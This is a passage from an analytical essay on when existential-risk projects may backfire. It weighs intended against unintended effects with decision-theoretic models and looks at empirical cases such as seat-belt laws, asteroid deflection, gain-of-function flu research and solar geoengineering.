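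The proposal's weakness is that we have to know where the ranges end to use it. If the lower end of the first project's range might be −11 rather than −1, its score might be −0.1 rather than 0.8. One judge thought the limits of our reasonable beliefs were "hopelessly fuzzy", so that we often couldn't even say that one option was better to some degree.

### Letting a coin decide

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* (2026), which won first prize, Elliott Thornley accepts most of DiGiovanni's assumptions. Thornley imagines a claim X about which we know so little that any probability from below 1% to above 99% is reasonable. We can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. DiGiovanni's rule doesn't favour either bet over saving one life for certain, because each bet is worth less than one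 life at one end of the range. But if we flip a fair coin to choose between the bets, we save 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X is. The coin flip is better than saving one life at every reasonable probability, so by DiGiovanni's rule we should prefer it.

Thornley argues more generally that if an action isn't the best available on any reasonable set of numbers, some random mixture of other actions is better on all of them. Thornley concludes that we should avoid such actions and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable set. In practice, that means picking a reasonable set of probabilities and maximising expected value, which is almost what people did before they considered unawareness.

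However, losing either of Thornley's bets harms no one, whereas existential risk projects can backfire. Suppose that a losing bet kills 100 people. The coin flip is then worth zero on every set of numbers, so saving one life for certain is better. The coin flip is better only if a losing bet kills fewer than 98 people. Randomising between projects whose harms are as large as their benefits gives us no reason to prefer them to a modest but certain good.

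It is also hard to tell which actions to avoid. Thornley's example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Reflection could hardly convince us that giving $5 was better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, so Thornley inferred that the $5 donation was never the best option. A commenter pointed out that it might still be exactly as good as the other two. Thornley conceded that this test fails and that the remaining test, whether an action could be at least joint best of everything available, is much harder to apply.

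Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called the argument neat but thought an option gets very little support from being best on one set of numbers. Staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one reasonable set and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

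## Whether the multiplier is the same on both sides

In the formula s + V(a − u), the same V multiplies the intended effect and the unintended one. This is right only if the catastrophe that the action makes less likely would destroy as much value as the one it makes more likely. Suppose an action lowers the chance of one catastrophe and raises the chance of another by a fifth as much, so the effect ratio is 0.2. If the second catastrophe is ten times as bad as the first, the action does twice as much harm as good.

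### Adding up several futures

We can allow for this as DiGiovanni did in the estimate for AI control, by giving each possible future its own value, v, and multiplying it by Δp, the change in its probability. The long-run term becomes:

Δp₁v₁ + Δp₂v₂ + Δp₃v₃ + …

The changes in probability add up to zero, so with only two futures, one with a catastrophe and one without, the sum equals V(a − u).

A shorter example of DiGiovanni's shows how the two formulas can disagree. A project moves 10% of probability from rule by rogue AIs to a good human future, and another 1% from rogue AIs to rule by malevolent humans. Suppose the first change is worth only 0.05 per unit of probability, because the AIs would have built something almost as good, and the second is worth −1. The total is:

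0.10 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.005 − 0.010 = −0.005

The good shift is ten times as large as the bad one, but the project still does more harm than good, because each unit of the bad shift matters 20 times as much.

DiGiovanni's own ranges are 70 to 75 for the value of the good human future, 40 to 65 for the rogue AIs' future, and 0 to 30 for the malevolent one. The least favourable combination gives 0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65), or −0.15, and the most favourable gives +3.4. The project does harm in only a small part of these ranges. Even with the other two values at their lowest, the rogue future has to be worth more than about 63.6 before the total turns negative, and at the midpoints of all three ranges the total is about +1.6. DiGiovanni won't call a project better than nothing if it does harm on any reasonable set of numbers, so even this small part is enough to rule that judgement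 out. Someone who averages over the ranges would still support the project.

Extinctions also differ in how much of the future they destroy. Vasco Grilo estimates in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* that a repeat of the mass extinction of 66 million years ago would have only a 0.05% chance of being permanent in its effects, since another intelligent species could evolve. If so, preventing such an extinction is worth about 1/2,000 as much as preventing one with no recovery. Ariel Simnegar, a commenter, objected that a new species would probably need millions of years to evolve, and that a vast amount of space would pass out of reach in the meantime. The delay would matter even if life stayed on Earth. Ten million years out of a habitable billion is 1% of the future, which is about 20 times the loss from Grilo's small chance of no recovery.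 But 1% is still far less than all of V, so a side effect that made a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely might deserve a multiplier a hundred times larger than the one for an asteroid strike.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some long futures might be so miserable that extinction would be better. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future for humanity, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a painless extinction. A donation to either moves tiny amounts of probability between four futures. Pettigrew uses letters for the values of these futures, so the values in this table are only illustrations:

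| Future | Value | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | +3 | −2 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10 | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −100 | +1 | −2 |
| Change in expected value | | +220 | −20 |

The fund lowers the probability of extinction by six units, and one of those units goes to the miserable future, because an attempt to secure a long, happy future may produce a long, miserable one instead. If we count misery and extinction as equally bad, the effect ratio is one in six and the donation looks safe.

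The sum depends on how bad the misery is. If the miserable future is worse than −180, donating to the Quiet End Foundation is better than donating to the fund or doing nothing. If it is worse than −320, donating to the fund is also worse than doing nothing. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to assume that the misery is no further below extinction than the happiness is above it, but mentions in a footnote that some people think suffering can be more extreme than pleasure.

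Pettigrew's main argument, which doesn't depend on such extreme misery, is that expected value is the wrong rule for people who dislike risk. Sheila, a birdwatcher, enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but preferring the certain 49 hardly seems irrational. Pettigrew adopts the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, which permits this preference by giving more weight to the worse outcomes.

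A simple version of such a rule squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given level. A 50% chance of 100 species then counts as 25% of 100, or 25 species, and Sheila should take the 49. To apply the rule to the charities, suppose the long happy future has a 10% chance, the middling one 50%, extinction 39% and misery 1%. Three steps lead from the worst future to the best: from misery to extinction (worth 100), from extinction to the middling future (10), and from there to the happy one (90). A donation to the fund changes the chances of getting past these steps by −1, +5 and +3. A small change in a probability P changes P² by about 2P times as much, so the first step now counts 1.98 times, the second 1.2 times and the third only 0.2 times:

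−100 × 1.98 + 50 × 1.2 + 270 × 0.2 = −84

The fund's score has fallen from +220 to −84, and the same calculation raises the Quiet End Foundation's from −20 to +312, so a risk-averse donor should prefer to hasten extinction. Pettigrew reaches this conclusion in general terms, accepts that many people will find it troubling, and looks for ways to resist it. The conclusion depends on the odds as well as on the attitude to risk. If the happy future had a 60% chance and the middling one 20%, the fund would score +206 and the foundation +116, and the fund would be the best choice again.

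Pettigrew argues that a moral decision should reflect the attitudes to risk of everyone it affects, with extra weight for the risk-averse. Buchak used the same theory in a 2019 lecture to argue that, when spending a fixed sum, we should prioritise averting extinction over people's health today, and health today over improving the chance of a wonderful future. Aversion to risk favours preventing the worst outcome, which is extinction only if none of the futures being considered is worse.

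### Surviving in a worse world

An action can also make the future worse without making any catastrophe more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

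Suppose a future without the world government is worth 100 if humanity survives. Refusing the government gives a 99% chance of that future, for an expected value of 99. Accepting it makes survival certain, but the future is worth only 95. Forethought divides the change in expected value from accepting into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of survival times the value the surviving future would have had anyway, or 0.01 × 100 = +1. The trajectory impact is the new probability of survival times the change in the value of the surviving future, or 1 × −5 = −5. The total is −4.

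A loss of 5% isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't appear in *u*, and the effect ratio is zero even though the action does harm. The government would be worth having only if it lowered the value of the future by less than 1%. Someone following Bostrom's maxipok rule would accept it in any case.

A single V would still be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and nothing we did could produce one in between. Forethought considers three reasons for believing this, including Bostrom's suggestion that many good enough civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might arrange never to hear the arguments.

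A second reason is that goodness may have an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy people living on an unspoilt Earth are already near that limit, most civilisations that survive might come close to it. But badness may have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, and filling them all with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy Earth is good. Anyone who accepts both claims and gives such a future more than a one in 10²² chance has to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. V would then be negative, and preventing extinction would do harm even without side effects.

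The third reason is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than ordinary uses, which would make any future without it almost worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about that, but points out that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If the groups that use their resources best control 30% of space rather than 29%, the future gains a hundredth of its maximum value without any change in the probability of catastrophe.

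Intermediate futures therefore seem possible, and a project could affect which of them we get, though it is much harder to establish that a particular project would. The 5% loss under the world government is assumed in the story rather than estimated, and nobody knows how to measure such a change over billions of years. Still, anyone who defends a project that concentrates power or restricts freedom to prevent extinction has to include the quality of the surviving future in the comparison.

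### When the size of the future and the effects are linked

Uncertainty creates another difficulty, even if every catastrophe is equally bad. We don't know V or the net reduction in risk, n = a − u, and multiplying their estimated averages can give the wrong sign.

Take two equally likely cases, with V and n in convenient units. In the first, V is 100 and n is −1, so the project raises the risk. In the second, V is 1 and n is +3. On average, V is 50.5 and the project lowers the risk by 1, so multiplying the averages gives +50.5. The true expected value is half of −100 plus half of 3, or −48.5. The difference between the two answers is the covariance of V and n:

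E[V × n] = E[V] × E[n] + Cov(V, n)

Here E means the expected value. The covariance is positive if V and n tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are unrelated. In this example the covariance is −99, so the expected value of V × n is 50.5 × 1 − 99 = −48.5.

A negative link is easy to imagine. If the space settlement and digital minds behind the largest estimates of V are possible, research may also give people more powerful ways to destroy themselves, so a project that speeds up research may have its worst side effects when the most is at stake. A positive link is also possible, because a civilisation capable of settling space may be better at using safety research, which would make the project more valuable than the averages suggest.

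Grilo proposes a different kind of link, in which risks are harder to reduce when more is at stake. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this as a starting assumption but said that the stakes themselves couldn't make a risk harder to reduce. The link might exist because people have already taken the best opportunities to prevent very bad outcomes. Whether or not the link is causal, the covariance in the formula is negative if *a* is smaller whenever V is large but *u* isn't.

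The link matters most when estimates of V differ by many orders of magnitude, because the largest estimate then accounts for almost all of the expected value. This affects Chappell's argument from a single credible model. With the same odds as before, a 99% chance of 10¹¹ future lives and a 1% chance of 10²⁴, suppose a project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ in the first case but raises it by 10⁻⁹ in the second. On average, the project reduces the risk by almost 10⁻⁸. But the likely case adds only 990 expected lives, while the unlikely one subtracts ten trillion. Anyone who relies on an unlikely but enormous future should therefore ask whether the project would lower the risk in that future, rather than whether it probably lowers the risk.

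### One-off effects and lasting ones

V also depends on what happens after the present danger has passed. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same extinction risk, r, and the same value, c. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is c/r, so an absolute cut of *a* in this century's risk is worth a × c/r. With a risk of 10% per century, survival is worth only ten centuries, and removing this century's risk completely would gain 0.1 × c/0.1 = c, the value of one century. The gain from complete removal is the same for any r, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less expected future to save.

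Now suppose the project has a side effect that lasts beyond the century, such as a published technique that nobody can withdraw. If it adds *u* to the risk in every century from now on, the loss is about u × c/r². The side effect's multiplier is 1/r times that of the one-off cut, which is 10 times as large if the risk is 10% per century and 1,000 times as large if the risk is 0.1%.

For example, let each century contain ten billion lives. The project lowers this century's risk by one in a million, and its side effect adds one in a hundred million to the risk in every century, starting with this one:

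| Risk per century | Expected lives if we survive this century | Gain from the one-off cut | Loss from the lasting side effect | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹¹ | 100,000 | 10,000 | +90,000 |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 10 million | 100 million | −90 million |

The effect ratio within this century is 0.01 in every row, but the project does good in the first row and harm in the last. The only difference is that the last row has a lower background risk, and so a longer future. A longer future can change the sign of the long-run term here because the benefit is one-off and the harm is lasting, which could not happen with a single V.

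The difference can just as easily favour a project. If the project sets up an institution that lowers the risk in every century, and its side effect is a single dangerous experiment, the benefit has the larger multiplier. Many projects probably have both lasting benefits and lasting harms, and for those most of the difference disappears.

The time of perils hypothesis also limits the difference between the two multipliers. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries and the published technique is harmless afterwards, the side effect raises the risk in each of those centuries, so its multiplier is about five times that of the one-off cut. People who defend a huge V by predicting that danger will soon end can therefore reasonably say that most side effects will end with it, but they would need a separate argument for side effects that could bring the danger back.

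In separate work on whether we can predict our influence on the far future, Tarsney models the same problem with events that erase an effect. Suppose we save humanity from extinction. A later disaster might destroy it anyway. Or, if we had failed, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a similar civilisation. After either event, our action makes no further difference. If such events happen once every 10,000 years on average, the effect lasts 10,000 years on average, however long the universe remains habitable.

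Different effects can fade at different rates. A treaty might have a 1% chance of lapsing each year, while a published technique might have a 0.01% chance of becoming irrelevant. The treaty lasts 100 years on average and the danger from the technique lasts 10,000, so if they change the risk by equal amounts while they last, the technique matters far more. Forethought thinks that some political effects might hardly fade at all. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against backups, and the first groups to settle distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. Forethought considers this kind of lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. If that is right, an unintended change in who holds power shortly before lock-in could last as long as extinction.

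### Does averting extinction make the best futures more likely?

Multiplying a cut in extinction risk by the average size of the future assumes that people who escape extinction will have an average future. Grilo doubts this. He imagines 101 possible futures, worth 0, 9, 99, 999 and so on, up to about 10¹⁰⁰. The first is extinction in 2025. If preventing it moves all of its probability to the second future, the expected gain is at most 9, even though the average over all the futures may be astronomical. He thinks that probability is harder to move to futures further up the list, and that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026.

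Toby Crisford replied that if U is the expected value of the future given that humanity gets through next year, and p is the chance that it doesn't, then the overall expected value is (1 − p) × U. Lowering p by a small amount therefore gains U times that amount. The gain could vanish only if avoiding extinction next year made it more likely later by just enough to cancel the benefit. Crisford saw no reason to expect this, and thought that people who had just averted one disaster would, if anything, be better at averting the next. Grilo accepted that his own view implies higher risks in later years, but said this was because small changes in outcome are easier to achieve, not because people would become worse at prevention.

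Crisford's algebra is correct if the people saved have the same prospects as other survivors. They might not, because a world that comes close to extinction may be unusually reckless or unlucky, and its next disaster may arrive soon. If such worlds have a tenth of the usual prospects, the multiplier for *a* falls to a tenth of U. But Grilo needs a far greater reduction. If U is 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 100 million lives in expectation. To reduce that to one life, the worlds saved would need to have a hundred-millionth of the usual prospects.

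Other commenters gave reasons to doubt that prospects could be so poor. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that birth takes up about a millionth of a lifetime, yet medical care during it can add decades to a life. Dan Keys asked readers to imagine many civilisations like ours. If some of them survive near misses and then flourish, some of those that were destroyed would also have flourished with slightly better luck. Grilo answered that flourishing on an astronomical scale is vanishingly rare. That may be true, but it is a reason to lower the estimate of U, not to think that averting extinction achieves less than U times the change in risk. Crisford also suspected that U isn't astronomical.

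Grilo also asked for an example of an action whose measured effects on welfare last more than a few centuries, and took the absence of one as evidence that effects fade. Cotton-Barratt thought the absence mainly showed how bad we are at measuring long-term effects. This seems right for extinction, which would be permanent whatever we measured about past projects.

If Grilo is right that probability is hard to move over long distances, the same should apply to side effects. Crisford pointed out that deliberately causing extinction would destroy the whole expected value of the future, however large it was. Grilo agreed, but thought raising the risk of extinction to 100% would be as hard as moving probability in the opposite direction. On that view, both multipliers shrink together, and the effect ratio still determines the sign.

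The worry about unlucky worlds reduces the multiplier more for benefits than for harms. A project averts extinction in worlds that were already in serious danger, but an accident could destroy a world that would otherwise have been safe. If the worlds saved have a tenth of the prospects of the worlds destroyed, the project does more harm than good once the effect ratio is above 0.1.

### When the simple ratio is enough

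Let Vₐ be the value of each unit of probability in the intended effect, and Vᵤ the value of each unit in the unintended one. If the quality of the surviving future doesn't change, the long-run term is a × Vₐ − u × Vᵤ. When both values are positive, the action does harm if u/a is greater than Vₐ/Vᵤ. When the values are equal, this reduces to the original test, whether the effect ratio is above 1.

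We don't need to know the two values exactly. If the effect ratio is 0.01, the unintended effect would have to be over 100 times as bad per unit as the intended effect is good before the net effect became negative, so an error of a factor of two or three wouldn't matter. If the ratio is 0.5, an error of a factor of two is enough to remove the benefit. Multiplying every future's value by the same number changes neither result, but finding out that one kind of future is much larger than the others might change both.

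The simple ratio works fairly well for asteroid deflection. The intended effect is fewer natural impacts and the feared side effect is deliberate ones, so both sides involve the same kind of catastrophe. The ability to move asteroids would also probably last about as long as the protection it provides. In the world government example, the project trades a lower risk of extinction for a permanently worse society, and we can't tell from any ratio of probabilities whether that is a good exchange.

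## How often protective measures backfire

We can't measure the effect ratio of work on existential risk directly, but ordinary safety policy is easier to study. Governments record road deaths every year, and economists have argued for half a century about whether road safety rules also cause some deaths.

### Failing and making things worse

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished three objections that people raise against almost any reform. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) summarises them: the reform may worsen the problem it was meant to solve (perversity), have no effect on it (futility), or endanger some other goal (jeopardy). A perverse safety measure has an effect ratio above 1. A futile one has a ratio of 1, because it either has no intended effect or has one that its side effects cancel. Jeopardy covers a measure that protects against one catastrophe but makes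 a different one more likely.

In a 1988 lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Hirschman traced claims that political action backfires through two centuries of argument about revolution, voting rights and welfare. He accepted that perverse effects "show up here and there", but thought that critics alleged them far more often than they occurred. Some policies have hardly any side effects. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. More often, side effects cancel only part of the gain. Compulsory seat belts might cause a few accidents by making some drivers less careful, but Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise.

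He also argued that we should expect this pattern because governments make most policies in small steps and repeat them, so they can notice and correct measures that do harm.

### Seat belts and careless driving

The idea that drivers cancel out safety gains by taking more risks is older than seat-belt laws. A passage from the 1930s, reproduced in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), argues that better brakes won't make driving safer, because drivers soon learn they can stop in a shorter distance and then leave themselves less room.

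The economist Sam Peltzman turned this into a statistical claim in 1975. US regulations of the 1960s had required seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the regulations, and found no benefit. He concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which made accidents more frequent but less harmful. The most famous example of a safety rule undone by its side effects is therefore a claim of futility rather than perversity, with an effect ratio of about 1.

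Other researchers soon disputed it. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* called the conclusions unwarranted. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still thinks every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says the continuing debate is about how much.

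To measure the offset, researchers have to separate the effect of seat belts from the reasons people wear them. Drivers are more likely to buckle up where roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison between places can make belts seem to increase deaths. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, addressed this problem by using changes in belt use caused by seat-belt laws. Almost every US state passed such a law between 1984 and 1997, but in different years and with different enforcement. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 where they could enforce the law only after stopping the driver for something else. Cohen and Einav used these increases to estimate how belt use affected deaths, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from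 year to year.

Cohen and Einav looked separately at deaths inside and outside cars. A seat belt can protect someone inside, but it can affect a pedestrian or cyclist only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise. In the simplest comparison, those deaths did rise with belt use. Once the researchers allowed for the reasons people wear belts, the rise was no longer statistically significant, while deaths inside cars clearly fell. They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year.

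There could still be a real offset even though the result isn't significant, but their figures limit how large it could be. Their central estimate, converted to lives in the same way, is about 18 extra deaths among people outside cars for each percentage point, which would cancel 13% of the gain. At the upper end of the usual margin of error, it is about 54 deaths, or 40%. Another version of their model gives a small fall in deaths outside cars.

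One of Cohen and Einav's results does look like Peltzman's effect. In one version of their analysis, states with the stricter kind of law had about 9% more deaths outside cars, which they couldn't explain. The increase disappeared in another version. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year, and in the same analysis, deaths inside cars fell by about 6%. If the increase was real and applied nationwide, the laws would have prevented roughly 2,100 deaths and caused about 440, an effect ratio of 0.2.

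These ratios leave out any deaths of car occupants caused by carelessness, because the estimate for occupants already includes them. The federal government had expected a rise in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav expected it to save 1,500 to 3,000. If careless driving accounted for the whole shortfall, it would have cancelled between 46% and 73% of the benefit, and the laws would still have saved lives on balance. Cohen and Einav attribute most of the difference to how the government measured belt use.

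In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced the earlier results and found that the main finding also held with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. The stricter laws cut deaths among occupants by 5–9%, while the weaker laws had smaller effects that depended on the method. Most estimates show no clear change in deaths outside cars, but in three of the four estimates that gave more weight to populous states, switching from a weak law to a strict one was associated with more of those deaths.

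Other safety devices have done worse. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour. In their own study of individual drivers, airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Racing drivers have even more reason to convert safety into speed. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. These are again cases of futility, with ratios near 1.

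A much weaker measure truly backfired when highway authorities used electronic road signs to tell drivers how many people had died on the roads that year. Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen found, in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022), that displaying such a message raised the number of crashes over the next 10 kilometres by 4.5%, about as much harm as raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. In *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers*, they attribute the increase to drivers paying less attention to the road.

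The signs had a small side effect, but it outweighed their even smaller benefit. A seat belt improves a person's chances in a crash so much that its benefit can outweigh the harm from a good deal of careless driving. Existential risk projects are more like the signs. Their intended effects are often around 10⁻¹¹ or less, so a harm that is tiny by ordinary standards can still be larger.

### Steering asteroids

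People worry that technology for asteroid defence could also cause an impact. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that any method able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto it. The second task is harder, but they didn't think it was orders of magnitude harder.

Sagan and Ostro estimated that an impact large enough to disrupt civilisation happens about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. They supported searching for asteroids but opposed building a deflection system before anyone had found an object to deflect. They pointed out that modern states are sometimes controlled by leaders such as Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive. They also mentioned religious fanatics and careless technicians.

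In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. A deflection system that removed 90% of that risk would still raise the total risk if it created more than a 9 in 10 million chance per century of such a catastrophe through misuse or accident. That threshold is less than one in a hundred million per year.

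Not every attempt at misuse would succeed, and few impacts would kill everyone. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that somebody with access to the system tries to direct a large asteroid at the Earth, a 1 in 10 chance that the attempt works, and a 1 in 100 chance that the impact ends humanity. The chance that misuse ends humanity is then one in a million per century, which gives an effect ratio of 1.1. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempt from a 1 in 10,000 chance, but at the lower figure the ratio is 0.11 and the system is clearly worth having.

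The threshold also falls as the natural risk falls. That risk is only about one in 150 million per century on the figures behind Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid estimate. The system would then do more harm than good if misuse added a risk of more than about one in 170 million.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives the fullest reply. An attacker has to put the asteroid on a path that hits the Earth, while a defender can divert it onto almost any other path. Asteroids take months to arrive and are hard to hide, so the intended victims might have time to deflect them. An impact would also devastate the attacker's own country, which makes asteroids poor weapons for ordinary military purposes. Anyone who wanted to kill everybody would find biological weapons cheaper and simpler.

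The last point matters most, because *u* is the net increase in risk. If a murderous government would otherwise have used a pathogen just as likely to succeed, giving it the means to move asteroids adds nothing to the total risk. The argument about military usefulness is weaker, since the people Sagan and Ostro feared weren't looking for a useful weapon. The argument about pushing the asteroid back works only if somebody other than the attacker has a system ready. Founders Pledge thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely, but gives no probability to compare with 9 in 10 million. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but adds that it may still be the bigger risk.

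Sagan and Ostro's best argument is that there would probably be time to build a deflection system after finding a dangerous asteroid, since a good survey would probably reveal one decades before it arrived. Building a system now would mainly help against objects that appear with little warning, mostly comets from the outer Solar System. These comets make up perhaps a quarter of the serious hazard and may give only a few months' notice, and Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone could afford a defence against them. So building early, rather than waiting, would remove much less than 90% of the natural risk, but would expose the world to misuse for every extra decade the system exists.

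In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit. Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* describes the European Space Agency's plan to send a second spacecraft to inspect the results in 2026. Neither mission enables anyone to aim a large asteroid at the Earth, but both add to the knowledge needed to do so.

Detection avoids most of this problem, because a telescope can't move anything. It also provides much of the protection by itself, since most of the risk from a large asteroid comes from not knowing where it is, and that part disappears once astronomers have tracked it and found that it will miss. According to a projection in Scientific American, once surveys had found 98% of about 4,000 large objects, one of the remaining 80 would hit Earth only once in five million years.

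Even detection may have a small side effect. When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids up to a kilometre across, and only about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into the Earth. A complete catalogue of the full population, about 2,000, would offer a suitable object roughly every five years. Sagan and Ostro also feared that maps crowded with asteroid orbits would alarm the public and create pressure for a deflection system. A catalogue helps an attacker only if somebody builds such a system, so the case for detection is strongest when deflection systems are postponed.

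### Enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape. Friederich also mentions the danger that the results could inform people who want to make biological weapons.

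Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the first danger in a 2014 article that called for a moratorium. US laboratories with the second-highest level of containment had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5–60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01–0.1% chance per year that a laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1–10% chance of starting one.

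Fouchier replied in 2015 that an accident of this kind at his own laboratory should happen less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest. They disagreed mainly about which record applied. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average for many laboratories. Fouchier argued that his laboratory had extra protection, including stricter containment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans to quarantine anyone exposed, and he lowered his estimate accordingly.

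Reductions like these can produce extremely small numbers if the safeguards fail independently. Six safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in a million. But if a mistake that happens one time in a thousand defeats all six, the chance of total failure is about one in a thousand. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out samples of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Containment equipment gives little protection when the people handling a virus don't know they have it. An estimate of once in 33 billion years requires near-certainty that no such mistake can happen, and no laboratory's record is long enough to justify that certainty. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may still be too high for the best laboratories, since an average includes careless ones.

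Both estimates leave out the pandemics the research might prevent, so neither is an effect ratio. Four flu pandemics have begun naturally since 1900, or about 3% a year. If a laboratory pandemic would be as bad as a natural one, a year of research in one laboratory would have to lower that annual rate by 0.3% to 3% of its value to offset Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk. On Fouchier's estimate, a reduction of one part in a billion would be enough. An altered H5N1 virus might be far deadlier than ordinary flu, which would raise the required reduction. Supporters say the research improves surveillance and vaccines, while critics reply that safer methods could provide most of the same knowledge.

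A flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from about 1950, and it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If it came from a vaccine trial, a protective measure caused the kind of outbreak it was meant to prevent.

US policy has gone back and forth. The government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014, and in December 2017 replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before they did, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until new rules were ready, and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. Nobody settled the disagreement about the size of the risk during these eleven years.

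### Cooling the planet and cutting arsenals

Solar geoengineering would reflect a little sunlight back into space, most likely with tiny particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. If research on it weakens the resolve to cut emissions, as Friederich fears, the research could increase the warming it was meant to limit.

Suppose research creates a 20% chance of a programme that cools the planet by 1°C, so the expected cooling is 0.2°C. If the prospect of the programme weakens emission cuts enough to add 0.1°C of warming, the effect ratio is 0.5, and if it adds 0.3°C, the ratio is 1.5. In the 80% of cases where nobody runs the programme, the world gets the extra warming and no cooling.

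Recent evidence suggests that learning about solar geoengineering does little to weaken the public's support for climate action. In an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo (2024), 2,284 Americans read about solar geoengineering, climate change in general, or an unrelated topic. They then decided whether to give money they had earned to climate charities and whether to follow links to petitions, and said whether they supported a carbon tax and planned to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and the sample was large enough to rule out a meaningfully large one.

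This is good evidence against the idea that people relax as soon as they hear of a technical fix, but weaker evidence about governments. A minister choosing between an unpopular fuel tax and a promise of future cooling has a stronger motive to relax than someone deciding what to do with a few dollars, and so does an oil company.

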